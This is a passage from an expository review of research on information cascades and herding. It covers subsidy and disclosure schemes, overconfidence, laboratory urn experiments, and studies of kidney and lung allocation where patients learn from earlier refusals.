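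But if she accepts despite the offer, her acceptance is stronger evidence than usual. The public odds become 121 to 1 instead of 101 to 1, so the next person is harder to sway. At odds of 999 to 1, the planner would have to offer 0.98 to get the same cutoff.

### Large offers that almost nobody collects

Brandl and colleagues also proved that a planner who has an infinite budget and reveals the whole history can use subsidies to make learning efficient while spending as little as she likes. She offers money only for the unpopular action, and only when the public belief is extreme. If the herd is right, very few people receive a signal strong enough to make them take the unpopular action and collect the subsidy.

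With evenly distributed beliefs and no planner, a person's cutoff for breaking a correct herd shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is her position in the queue. One subsidy scheme keeps the cutoff at or above η/*t*^(2/3), where η is a small constant. The chance that someone in a correct herd takes the wrong action and collects the subsidy then shrinks like 1/*t*^(4/3), so these chances have a finite sum. The evidence from each action shrinks only like 1/*t*^(2/3), so the total evidence grows without limit. Learning is therefore efficient, and reducing η reduces the payments.

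The same scheme can be useless to a given population. With η = 0.05, even an unbroken run of acceptances would not trigger an offer to any of the first thousand people, so they behave exactly as they would without a planner. Over the whole infinite queue, the scheme reduces the expected number of errors from infinite to finite. The expected payments to everyone after the first thousand add up to less than 0.3 per cent of the value of one right choice.

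The impossibility result does not cover finite queues either. Withholding information can help some of them considerably, as in the case of the first group of seven. It can also reduce errors when learning is already efficient. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, each person has a small chance of seeing proof of the quality and otherwise gets a signal that is right two thirds of the time. If everyone sees all earlier choices, people copy the first person until someone has proof that she was wrong. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the chance of starting a wrong herd falls from about 1/3 to 7/27. If one person in a thousand sees proof, the expected number of errors falls from roughly 333 to 259. It is not yet known which disclosure policy minimises the expected number of errors.

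A planner who could dictate people's cutoffs would not need any money. With the same signals, she could make learning efficient by having people break herds on somewhat weaker evidence than they would require on their own. The obstacle is that people want to make the best choice for themselves.

### Mistakes that do the planner's work

People who misjudge their evidence may rely on their own signals more than is good for them, which is what a planner would want. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) studies groups in which some members are overconfident and ignore the herd. These members' actions reveal their private information, but they make more mistakes and die off more often. The best proportion of such people depends on the size of the group, the accuracy of their signals and how overconfident they are.

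In the binary example, suppose all twenty people have signals of accuracy 0.7, but each believes that her own has accuracy 0.9 and judges everyone else's correctly. She will then follow her own signal against a lead of two signals but not against a lead of three. Everyone therefore follows her own signal until one side leads by three, which is almost exactly what the planner would order. The expected number of right choices is 17.1, the same to one decimal place as under the planner's best orders.

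In a queue of three people, the same overconfidence would slightly reduce the number who choose correctly, from 2.14 to 2.10, because nobody is left to benefit from it. More extreme overconfidence would also do harm in the queue of twenty. If all twenty ignored one another, only 14 would choose correctly.

Underrating other people has a similar effect. Arieli and colleagues studied condescension, where people understand their own signals but think that others receive strong signals less often than they do. If the true tail of the signals behaves like *x*ᵅ, people believe that everyone else's has a higher exponent. Learning is efficient whenever the believed exponent exceeds the true one by less than 1, even for signals that would make learning inefficient among people without this bias.

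This works for the same reason as the subsidies. With evenly distributed beliefs, the true exponent is 1. People who think others' exponent is 1.5 lower their cutoffs in proportion to 1/*t*^(2/3), the same rate as under the planner's offers. If they think it is 2 or more, the cutoffs fall so slowly that people keep breaking correct herds, and both actions continue forever. If people overrate others even slightly, they stop using their own signals too soon, and a wrong herd can last forever even though signals are unbounded.

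Each person would still do better if she alone corrected her mistake. Her mistake benefits the people behind her, so this is no argument for any individual to be overconfident. The condescension theorem uses the same criterion as the work on subsidies, so it does not establish how large a group must be before the bias helps.

### When copying adds information

So far, copying has hurt the queue because the person who copies doesn't reveal her signal. But someone with no signal has nothing to reveal, and *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) showed that more copying by such people can make a herd more informative.

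In this model, each person sees how many of the last *m* people accepted, but not what those people knew or what accepting cost them. Some people know the quality, and others have no information of their own. People with low costs should always accept, while those with high costs should accept only if quality is High. The process has been running for so long that nobody can tell when it started.

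Suppose that half the people have high costs, a fifth know the quality, and everyone sees the last five choices. High and Low quality are initially equally likely, and an uninformed person with high costs accepts only if the probability of High quality is at least 0.8. If such people never join a herd, five acceptances in a row occur 7.8 per cent of the time under High quality and 3.1 per cent under Low. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so seeing five acceptances raises the probability of High quality to only 0.71. This is below 0.8, so uninformed people with high costs are right not to join.

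Now suppose that they always join after five acceptances. If quality is High, nobody has a reason to refuse, and the run never ends. If quality is Low, an informed person with high costs breaks the run after ten people on average, and a new run of five takes about 62 choices to form. People therefore always see five acceptances under High quality, but only 14 per cent of the time under Low. The likelihood ratio is 7.2 and the probability of High quality is 0.88, so they are right to join.

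Both patterns are equilibria, and the one with more copying is better. If high-cost people gain 1 by accepting High quality and lose 4 by accepting Low, those who are uninformed expect to gain about 0.22 in the equilibrium with more copying and nothing in the other. Antić and Pei proved that, whenever copying reinforces itself in this way, the equilibrium with the most copying is at least as good for every type of person as any other equilibrium.

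Copying helps here because it prolongs runs of acceptances. A person who sees five acceptances cannot tell how long the run has lasted, but longer runs have continued past more people who knew the truth. If she could see only the previous choice, copying would not change what she learned from it.

More copying can also make herds less informative. In a second version of the model, uninformed people do not know that the option exists unless someone among the last *m* has taken it. An acceptance after a long gap is then especially good evidence, because only an informed person could have made it. Copying makes such gaps rarer, and this loss outweighs the gain from longer runs if most people have low costs and few are informed.

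These results do not contradict the case for leaning against the crowd, because the people who copy in them have no private evidence to reveal. They also describe an average over a process with no first person, so they don't show how the first twenty people would fare. A planner who wants to discourage copying in a finite queue would first have to know whether the people copying had private evidence.

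## Evidence from experiments and from organ offers

Researchers running a laboratory experiment give each participant private evidence, so they know what evidence a participant had when she copied others. Those studying organ allocation see only acceptances and refusals and must infer what patients and physicians believed. Experiments therefore give better evidence about when people copy, but the organ data come from decisions with much higher stakes.

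### Predictions about urns

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the binary model into a game with two urns. The urns contain the same two kinds of ball in different proportions, and the experimenter picks one urn at random without revealing which. Participants take turns looking privately at one ball from the chosen urn and announcing which urn they think it is. They hear the earlier predictions but do not see the balls that earlier participants saw. Anyone who predicts correctly earns money.

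Cascades formed in most rounds where earlier predictions favoured one urn strongly enough that a rational person would ignore her own ball. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also tried other payoffs. Many cascades also formed in a version that gave participants an incentive to agree with each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, rather than students, followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

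These results show that people do sometimes abandon their own evidence. They don't show whether people do so at the right point.

### How much contrary evidence people require

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments of this kind. The data cover 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. With so many decisions, he could estimate which action paid better in each situation, given the mistakes that earlier participants had made.

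The average participant ignored her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so once the odds exceeded 1 to 1.

In the urn game, suppose that one kind of ball makes up two thirds of one urn and one third of the other. Two people predict the same urn, and the third sees a ball that favours the other one. If the first two predicted according to their own balls, the odds in favour of their urn are 4 to 1, and her ball reduces these to 2 to 1, which is the average participant's threshold for copying. But if one in ten earlier predictions contradicts the ball that the predictor saw, the odds that her ball is misleading are only about 1.5 to 1. The average participant would then stick with her own ball and be right 40 per cent of the time, when copying would make her right 60 per cent of the time.

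When following others was the better choice, participants did so less than half the time. An earlier version of the paper reports that they earned 53 per cent of what was possible in these situations, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

These estimates may overstate the bias. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, recalculated the payoffs using the true accuracy of the signals. The bias towards one's own signal was then smaller, but the data were still inconsistent with fully rational behaviour.

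Weizsäcker's measure counts what a participant loses by ignoring others, but not what later participants learn from her choice. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues studied longer queues, of 20 and 40 people, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007). They estimated that participants gave their own signals more than twice the proper weight. The twenty overconfident people in the earlier example gave theirs about 2.6 times the proper weight, which brought them close to the planner's rule.

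Participants also make random mistakes, which a planner trying to help the group would not want, so the experiments do not establish that overweighting their own information helped the group. But the queue as a whole could still gain even if the people who refuse to copy lose a lot.

### When the last person and the group want different things

Brown and Pevnitskaya (2024) measured the two kinds of payoff separately in *Information Aggregation in Directed Networks*. They put 215 students in groups of five, gave them signals that were correct 70% of the time, and paid $9 for a correct choice. In one arrangement, everyone saw all earlier choices. In another, the first two people saw nothing, the next two saw one earlier choice each, and the last person saw all four.

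In the second arrangement, rational participants who follow their own signals when indifferent would reveal all four signals to the last person. She would be right with probability 0.837, compared with 0.819 if everyone saw the full history. But the group would average 3.64 correct choices instead of 3.79, because the middle participants would learn too little to improve on their own signals.

The experiment supported the prediction about the group. When positions were random, all five people chose correctly about 21 percentage points more often with the full history than in the second arrangement. The predicted advantage for the last person was worth only 16 cents, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

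In some sessions, participants bid for their positions and generally offered more for later ones, which shows that they understood the value of watching others. But those who understood it best moved to the back and left the early positions to people who made more mistakes, which can make a queue less accurate. In the arrangement designed to help the last person, her accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had acted rationally on the same signals.

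About 85 per cent of choices matched the rational benchmark. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants who erred tended to rely too much on others, and more so as they saw more choices. Among those who saw the full history and should have been indifferent, 85 per cent followed their own signal after seeing one choice, but only 44 per cent did after seeing three. The 44 per cent figure comes from just 36 decisions, and an indifferent person loses nothing either way, but it still counts against the idea that people always overweight their own evidence.

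### Reading too much into silence

The design of the urn game partly explains why most experiments found too little copying. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, point out that copying is optimal at a lead of two and no worse than following one's own signal at a lead of one, so participants have almost no opportunity to copy too soon. Their experiment hides refusals, which lets participants err by copying too much as well as too little.

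Participants in groups of 3, 10 or 19 decided whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a signal that was correct with probability 0.7 and saw how many people before her had invested, but not how many had declined or her own position. To keep timing from revealing positions, the researchers asked each participant in advance whether she would invest for each signal and each possible number of earlier investments. This also let them observe cascades directly, because they recorded each person's choice under both signals.

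Someone who sees no investments faces the same inference as a buyer who does not know how many others have refused an object. If people with good signals invest and people with bad signals do not, the odds that the project is good, after a good signal and no investments, are

(1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

in a group of *n* people. These odds always exceed 1, so she should invest. Cavatorta and colleagues proved that this remains her best choice whatever the others do, and that a cascade of refusals should therefore never occur.

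Such cascades were common. When participants saw no investments, 51 per cent of their plans in groups of 10 and 54 per cent in groups of 19 were to decline whichever signal they received.

| Group size | Chance the project is good after a good signal and no investments, in theory | The same chance given how participants behaved | Share who invested in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 64% | 71% |
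| 10 | 51% | 62% | 46% |
| 19 | 50% | 58% | 41% |

In theory, declining despite a good signal costs almost nothing in large groups, because the project is barely more likely to be good than bad. But many participants with good signals declined, so the absence of investments was weaker evidence that the project was bad than in theory, and the mistake cost more. In a group of 10, someone who declined despite a good signal had a 38 per cent chance of being right, whereas investing would have given her a 62 per cent chance. At £7 for a correct decision, declining cost her about £1.70 on average.

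Participants gave too little weight to good signals when nobody had invested and too much weight to bad signals when many had. In groups of 19, theory predicts that everyone invests regardless of their signal once seven people have invested, but participants in that situation planned to do so only 51 per cent of the time. Both errors reduced investment and did the most harm to good projects. In groups of 10, participants invested in 51 per cent of good projects instead of the predicted 83 per cent.

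The effect on welfare is clear in this experiment because the researchers know the true quality and can count everyone's payoff. Participants were right 66 per cent of the time in groups of 3, 61 per cent in groups of 10 and 63 per cent in groups of 19. Theory predicted 72 to 75 per cent. Participants would have been right 70 per cent of the time if they had followed only their own signals, so on average the opportunity to learn from others made them worse off.

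The same reluctance could have a different effect if only one person could take the object. Suppose ten people receive a sequential offer with hidden refusals, with an even prior and a cost of one half. Suppose also that they accept as often as participants in groups of 10 did when they saw no investments, which was on 46 per cent of good signals and 15 per cent of bad ones. Total surplus is then about 0.013, compared with 0.007 if they all accept exactly when they have a good signal. With three people and the acceptance rates from groups of 3, total surplus is 0.068, compared with 0.079 if they all accept exactly when they have a good signal. Excessive refusal hurts the person who refuses, but in a long queue it also stops some Low-quality objects from finding a taker. Evidence that people misread refusals is therefore not enough to show that this lowers total surplus in a market.

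### Kidneys in Texas

Zhang studied 9,384 decisions about kidneys of blood type A in a large Texas allocation area. Patients accepted 2.9 per cent of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in the queue. Someone eventually accepted each of the 275 kidneys in the sample, so it can't be used to count directly the good kidneys that were wasted.

The main difficulty is separating learning from shared information. A long run of refusals might mean that patients are learning from each other, or that every physician can see a defect in the organ that is missing from the researcher's data.

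Zhang first compared pairs of kidneys from the same donor, which have the same clinical measurements. In her sample of 58 pairs, the kidney accepted earlier went to the 30th patient on average and the other to the 45th. Zhang took the gap as early evidence of learning, but it is weak evidence because she sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted first. Sorting produces a gap even when the differences are pure chance. If the two positions were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 13 places, the average gap would also be 15.

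In a second test, she controlled for the recorded characteristics of patients and kidneys, including how long each kidney had been in cold storage. The odds of acceptance were about 1.4 per cent lower for each earlier refusal, and so about a third lower after thirty refusals. This pattern could still arise if the people deciding whether to accept a kidney saw defects that she could not.

In her third test, she addressed that possibility by fitting two models to the same decisions. In the first, patients see the hidden part of a kidney's quality, so they learn nothing from earlier patients' refusals. In the second, each patient has a private signal and also draws conclusions from those refusals. The second model fitted significantly better.

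The models differ because the second accounts for who refused. Patients with a perfect tissue match go to the top of the queue, so a refusal there is strong evidence that the kidney is poor. Patients just behind them can wait for an ideal kidney, so their refusals are only weak evidence of poor quality. In the estimates, a kidney's perceived quality drops after the first position, changes little for the next ten or so, and then falls faster as less demanding patients refuse. Zhang acknowledges that the result still depends on the assumed shapes of the distributions.

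She then used the estimates to simulate 10,000 kidneys under different rules. Patients either ignored earlier refusals, learned from them, or saw the private signals of everyone ahead of them. To count mistakes, she compared each decision with the one the patient would have made knowing the kidney's true quality.

| | Patients ignore refusals | Patients learn from refusals | Patients share signals |
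|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, share of decisions | 3.9% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| Wrong acceptances, share of decisions | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Total expected utility of patients | 64.9 | 88.6 | 102.2 |

Learning from refusals more than doubles the share of wrong refusals, yet it raises patients' total utility by more than a third. With perfect knowledge of quality, the total would be 102.6, so learning closes about 63 per cent of the gap between no learning and perfect knowledge. A patient who wrongly refuses a kidney keeps her priority for future ones, and someone behind her may take the one she declined, whereas a patient who wrongly accepts has used up a transplant on a poor kidney.

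Zhang therefore found strong copying and too many refusals, but also a large benefit from learning. Her simulations support telling patients why others refused. She writes that whether to suppress learning depends on whether the authorities want to use more kidneys or to maximise patients' utility.

In this simulation, the patients who do not learn know their place in the queue but ignore what it implies about the kidney. Part of the benefit of learning therefore comes from avoiding that mistake.

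*Herding in Quality Assessment* (De Mel, Munshi and colleagues, 2020) treats transplant centres as the decision makers. Doval and colleagues report that it found no significant improvement in the discard rate when learning between centres was removed, and contrast this with Zhang's finding that removing learning reduces waste. The results may differ because a centre with several patients in the same queue learns nothing new from its own earlier refusals. Both results concern the number of organs discarded, so they do not show whether patients gain from learning.

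### Lungs that everyone refused

Doval and colleagues used data that include the organs nobody accepted. They studied the lungs of 548 donors, which one large American organisation offered in 2019 and 2020. About 1,350 patients needed both lungs replaced, and the organisation offered each donor's lungs to about 60 of them on average. No patient accepted the lungs of 258 donors, or 47 per cent. These lungs were not obviously bad. Their donors were about three years older on average than donors whose lungs were accepted, and a standard measure of lung function was about 9 per cent lower.

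Patients respond to an offer in two stages. Within an hour they say whether they are interested, and more than 95 per cent say yes. They make a final decision later, when they know their position. With controls for medical characteristics and the factors that determine priority, position had no significant effect on the first decision. Each place further back lowered the odds of final acceptance by about 5 per cent, so ten places lowered them by about 42 per cent.

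The contrast between the stages suggests that patients learn from refusals, but it doesn't rule out a defect that all physicians can see. The first response takes about ten minutes on average and mostly reflects whether the patient is available, so a visible defect might affect only the second response.

Acceptance would also fall along the queue if patients learned nothing from earlier refusals, because refused lungs are worse on average. The observed acceptance rate is 21 per cent at the first position and 11 per cent at the second. Suppose that patients ignore earlier refusals, accept half the time after a good signal and never accept after a bad one. With the estimated prior of 0.38 and signal accuracy of 0.85, the rate would still fall from 21 to 17 per cent. The observed drop is larger, but better matches at the top of the queue may account for some of the difference.

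Doval and colleagues simulated what would happen if patients did not know their positions, and what would happen if they could see the signals of everyone ahead. The table converts their results into placements per hundred donors.

| | Patients know their position | Patients are blinded | Patients share signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality lungs placed | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| Low-quality lungs placed | 15 | 44 | 9 |
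| All lungs placed | 47 | 84 | 49 |
| Average utility per recipient | 2.52 | 1.83 | 2.71 |
| Total utility of recipients | 620 | 799 | 692 |

With positions known, about 8 of the 41 High-quality lungs go unused, which is a real loss from copying. But most of the 53 refused lungs are Low quality. Blinding places 36 or 37 more lungs per hundred donors, and about four in five of these are Low quality. "Low" refers only to the hidden part of quality, and Doval and colleagues note that such a lung may still suit some patients.

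Blinding lowers average utility by more than a quarter but raises the total by 29 per cent. How strongly the higher total supports blinding depends on how the study measures utility. Doval and colleagues credit each recipient with the expected value of choosing between accepting and refusing once she knows the lung's quality. This value is always at least 0.58, the value of refusing in the model. More transplants therefore raise the total almost automatically, because even a patient who receives a lung she would regret accepting adds at least 0.58, while a patient who refuses adds nothing.

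### What blinded patients would infer

The simulation also assumes that blinded patients act as if they were first in the queue. A patient who understood the system would infer that the offer reached her only because everyone ahead of her had refused. Asking all patients at once would not remove this inference, because the lungs go to the highest-ranked patient who says yes, so her answer matters only if everyone ahead of her says no.

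A simplified version of the model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose 60 patients have the estimated prior, signal accuracy and concern for quality, and differ only in a random personal reason for or against accepting, which is independent of quality. Set the average appeal of a transplant so that the first patient accepts half the time after a good signal. If positions are visible, the first patient accepts 21 per cent of the time overall and the second, if asked, 10 per cent, close to the rates in the data.

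If all the other patients act as if they were first, an offer alone should lower a blinded patient's probability that the organ is of High quality from 0.38 to 0.10. A good signal would then raise it only to 0.39, compared with 0.78 if she thought she was first. She should therefore be much choosier than the simulation assumes. As everyone becomes choosier, refusals become weaker evidence of low quality, and in equilibrium a good signal raises her probability to about 0.54.

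| | High-quality lungs placed | Low-quality lungs placed | All lungs placed | Expected gain per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients know their position | 91% | 35% | 57% | 0.67 |
| Blinded patients allow for refusals | 99% | 55% | 72% | 0.75 |
| Blinded patients act as if first | 100% | 99% | 99% | −2.43 |

The gain is measured relative to refusing, in units where a better blood-type match is worth about 0.8. If patients reason correctly, blinding increases placements by only about a third as much as it would if they acted as if they were first. It also makes them slightly better off, because early patients become choosier and more often leave the lungs for someone they suit better. If patients act as if they were first, they lose heavily on average. Yet Doval and colleagues' measure of total utility would rise by 29 per cent in this simplified version, as it does in their simulation.

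These numbers show that blinding can raise or lower welfare, depending on what blinded patients infer. They are not estimates of its actual effect, because real patients differ from one another and physicians may be able to tell which lungs suit whom. In the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues, participants who could not see refusals were too pessimistic, which is the opposite of acting as if they were first.

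Doval and colleagues also simulated changes in the order of offers. When the patients most likely to accept go first, their refusals are worse news for everyone behind them. The share of lungs placed falls from 47 to 46 per cent, but average utility rises from 2.52 to 2.75 because the recipients value the lungs more. Putting the least likely patients first makes refusals less informative and places 49 per cent of lungs, but average utility drops to 1.48. The number of transplants hardly changes, so the measure of utility is less of a problem than in the comparison with blinding. In these simulations, the order that makes refusals most informative is also the best for recipients.

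### Evidence from outcomes and randomised trials

Researchers can also study welfare by following patients after surgery. According to Doval and colleagues, most medical studies find that organs accepted further down the list have worse outcomes, but that the difference is no longer statistically significant after controls for the transplant centre. Centres that accept late offers tend to be larger and may be better at judging organs. Because these studies include only accepted organs, researchers cannot use them to determine how the refused ones would have performed.

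Medical researchers have called for a randomised trial in which some centres do not know their patients' positions in the queue. Researchers would then not have to assume what blinded patients infer. To measure welfare, they would need to follow patients who refuse organs as well as those who receive a transplant, because the extra organs placed could be mainly ones that patients would have done better to decline.

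In labour markets, researchers have randomised the signal of earlier rejection. Kroft and colleagues randomly assigned lengths of unemployment to fictitious applicants, so hidden differences between applicants could not explain the fall in callbacks. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment by Oberholzer-Gee with a similar result. Because these experiments measure callbacks for applicants who do not exist, they can identify how employers respond to a gap in employment, but not whether employers miss good workers or avoid bad matches.
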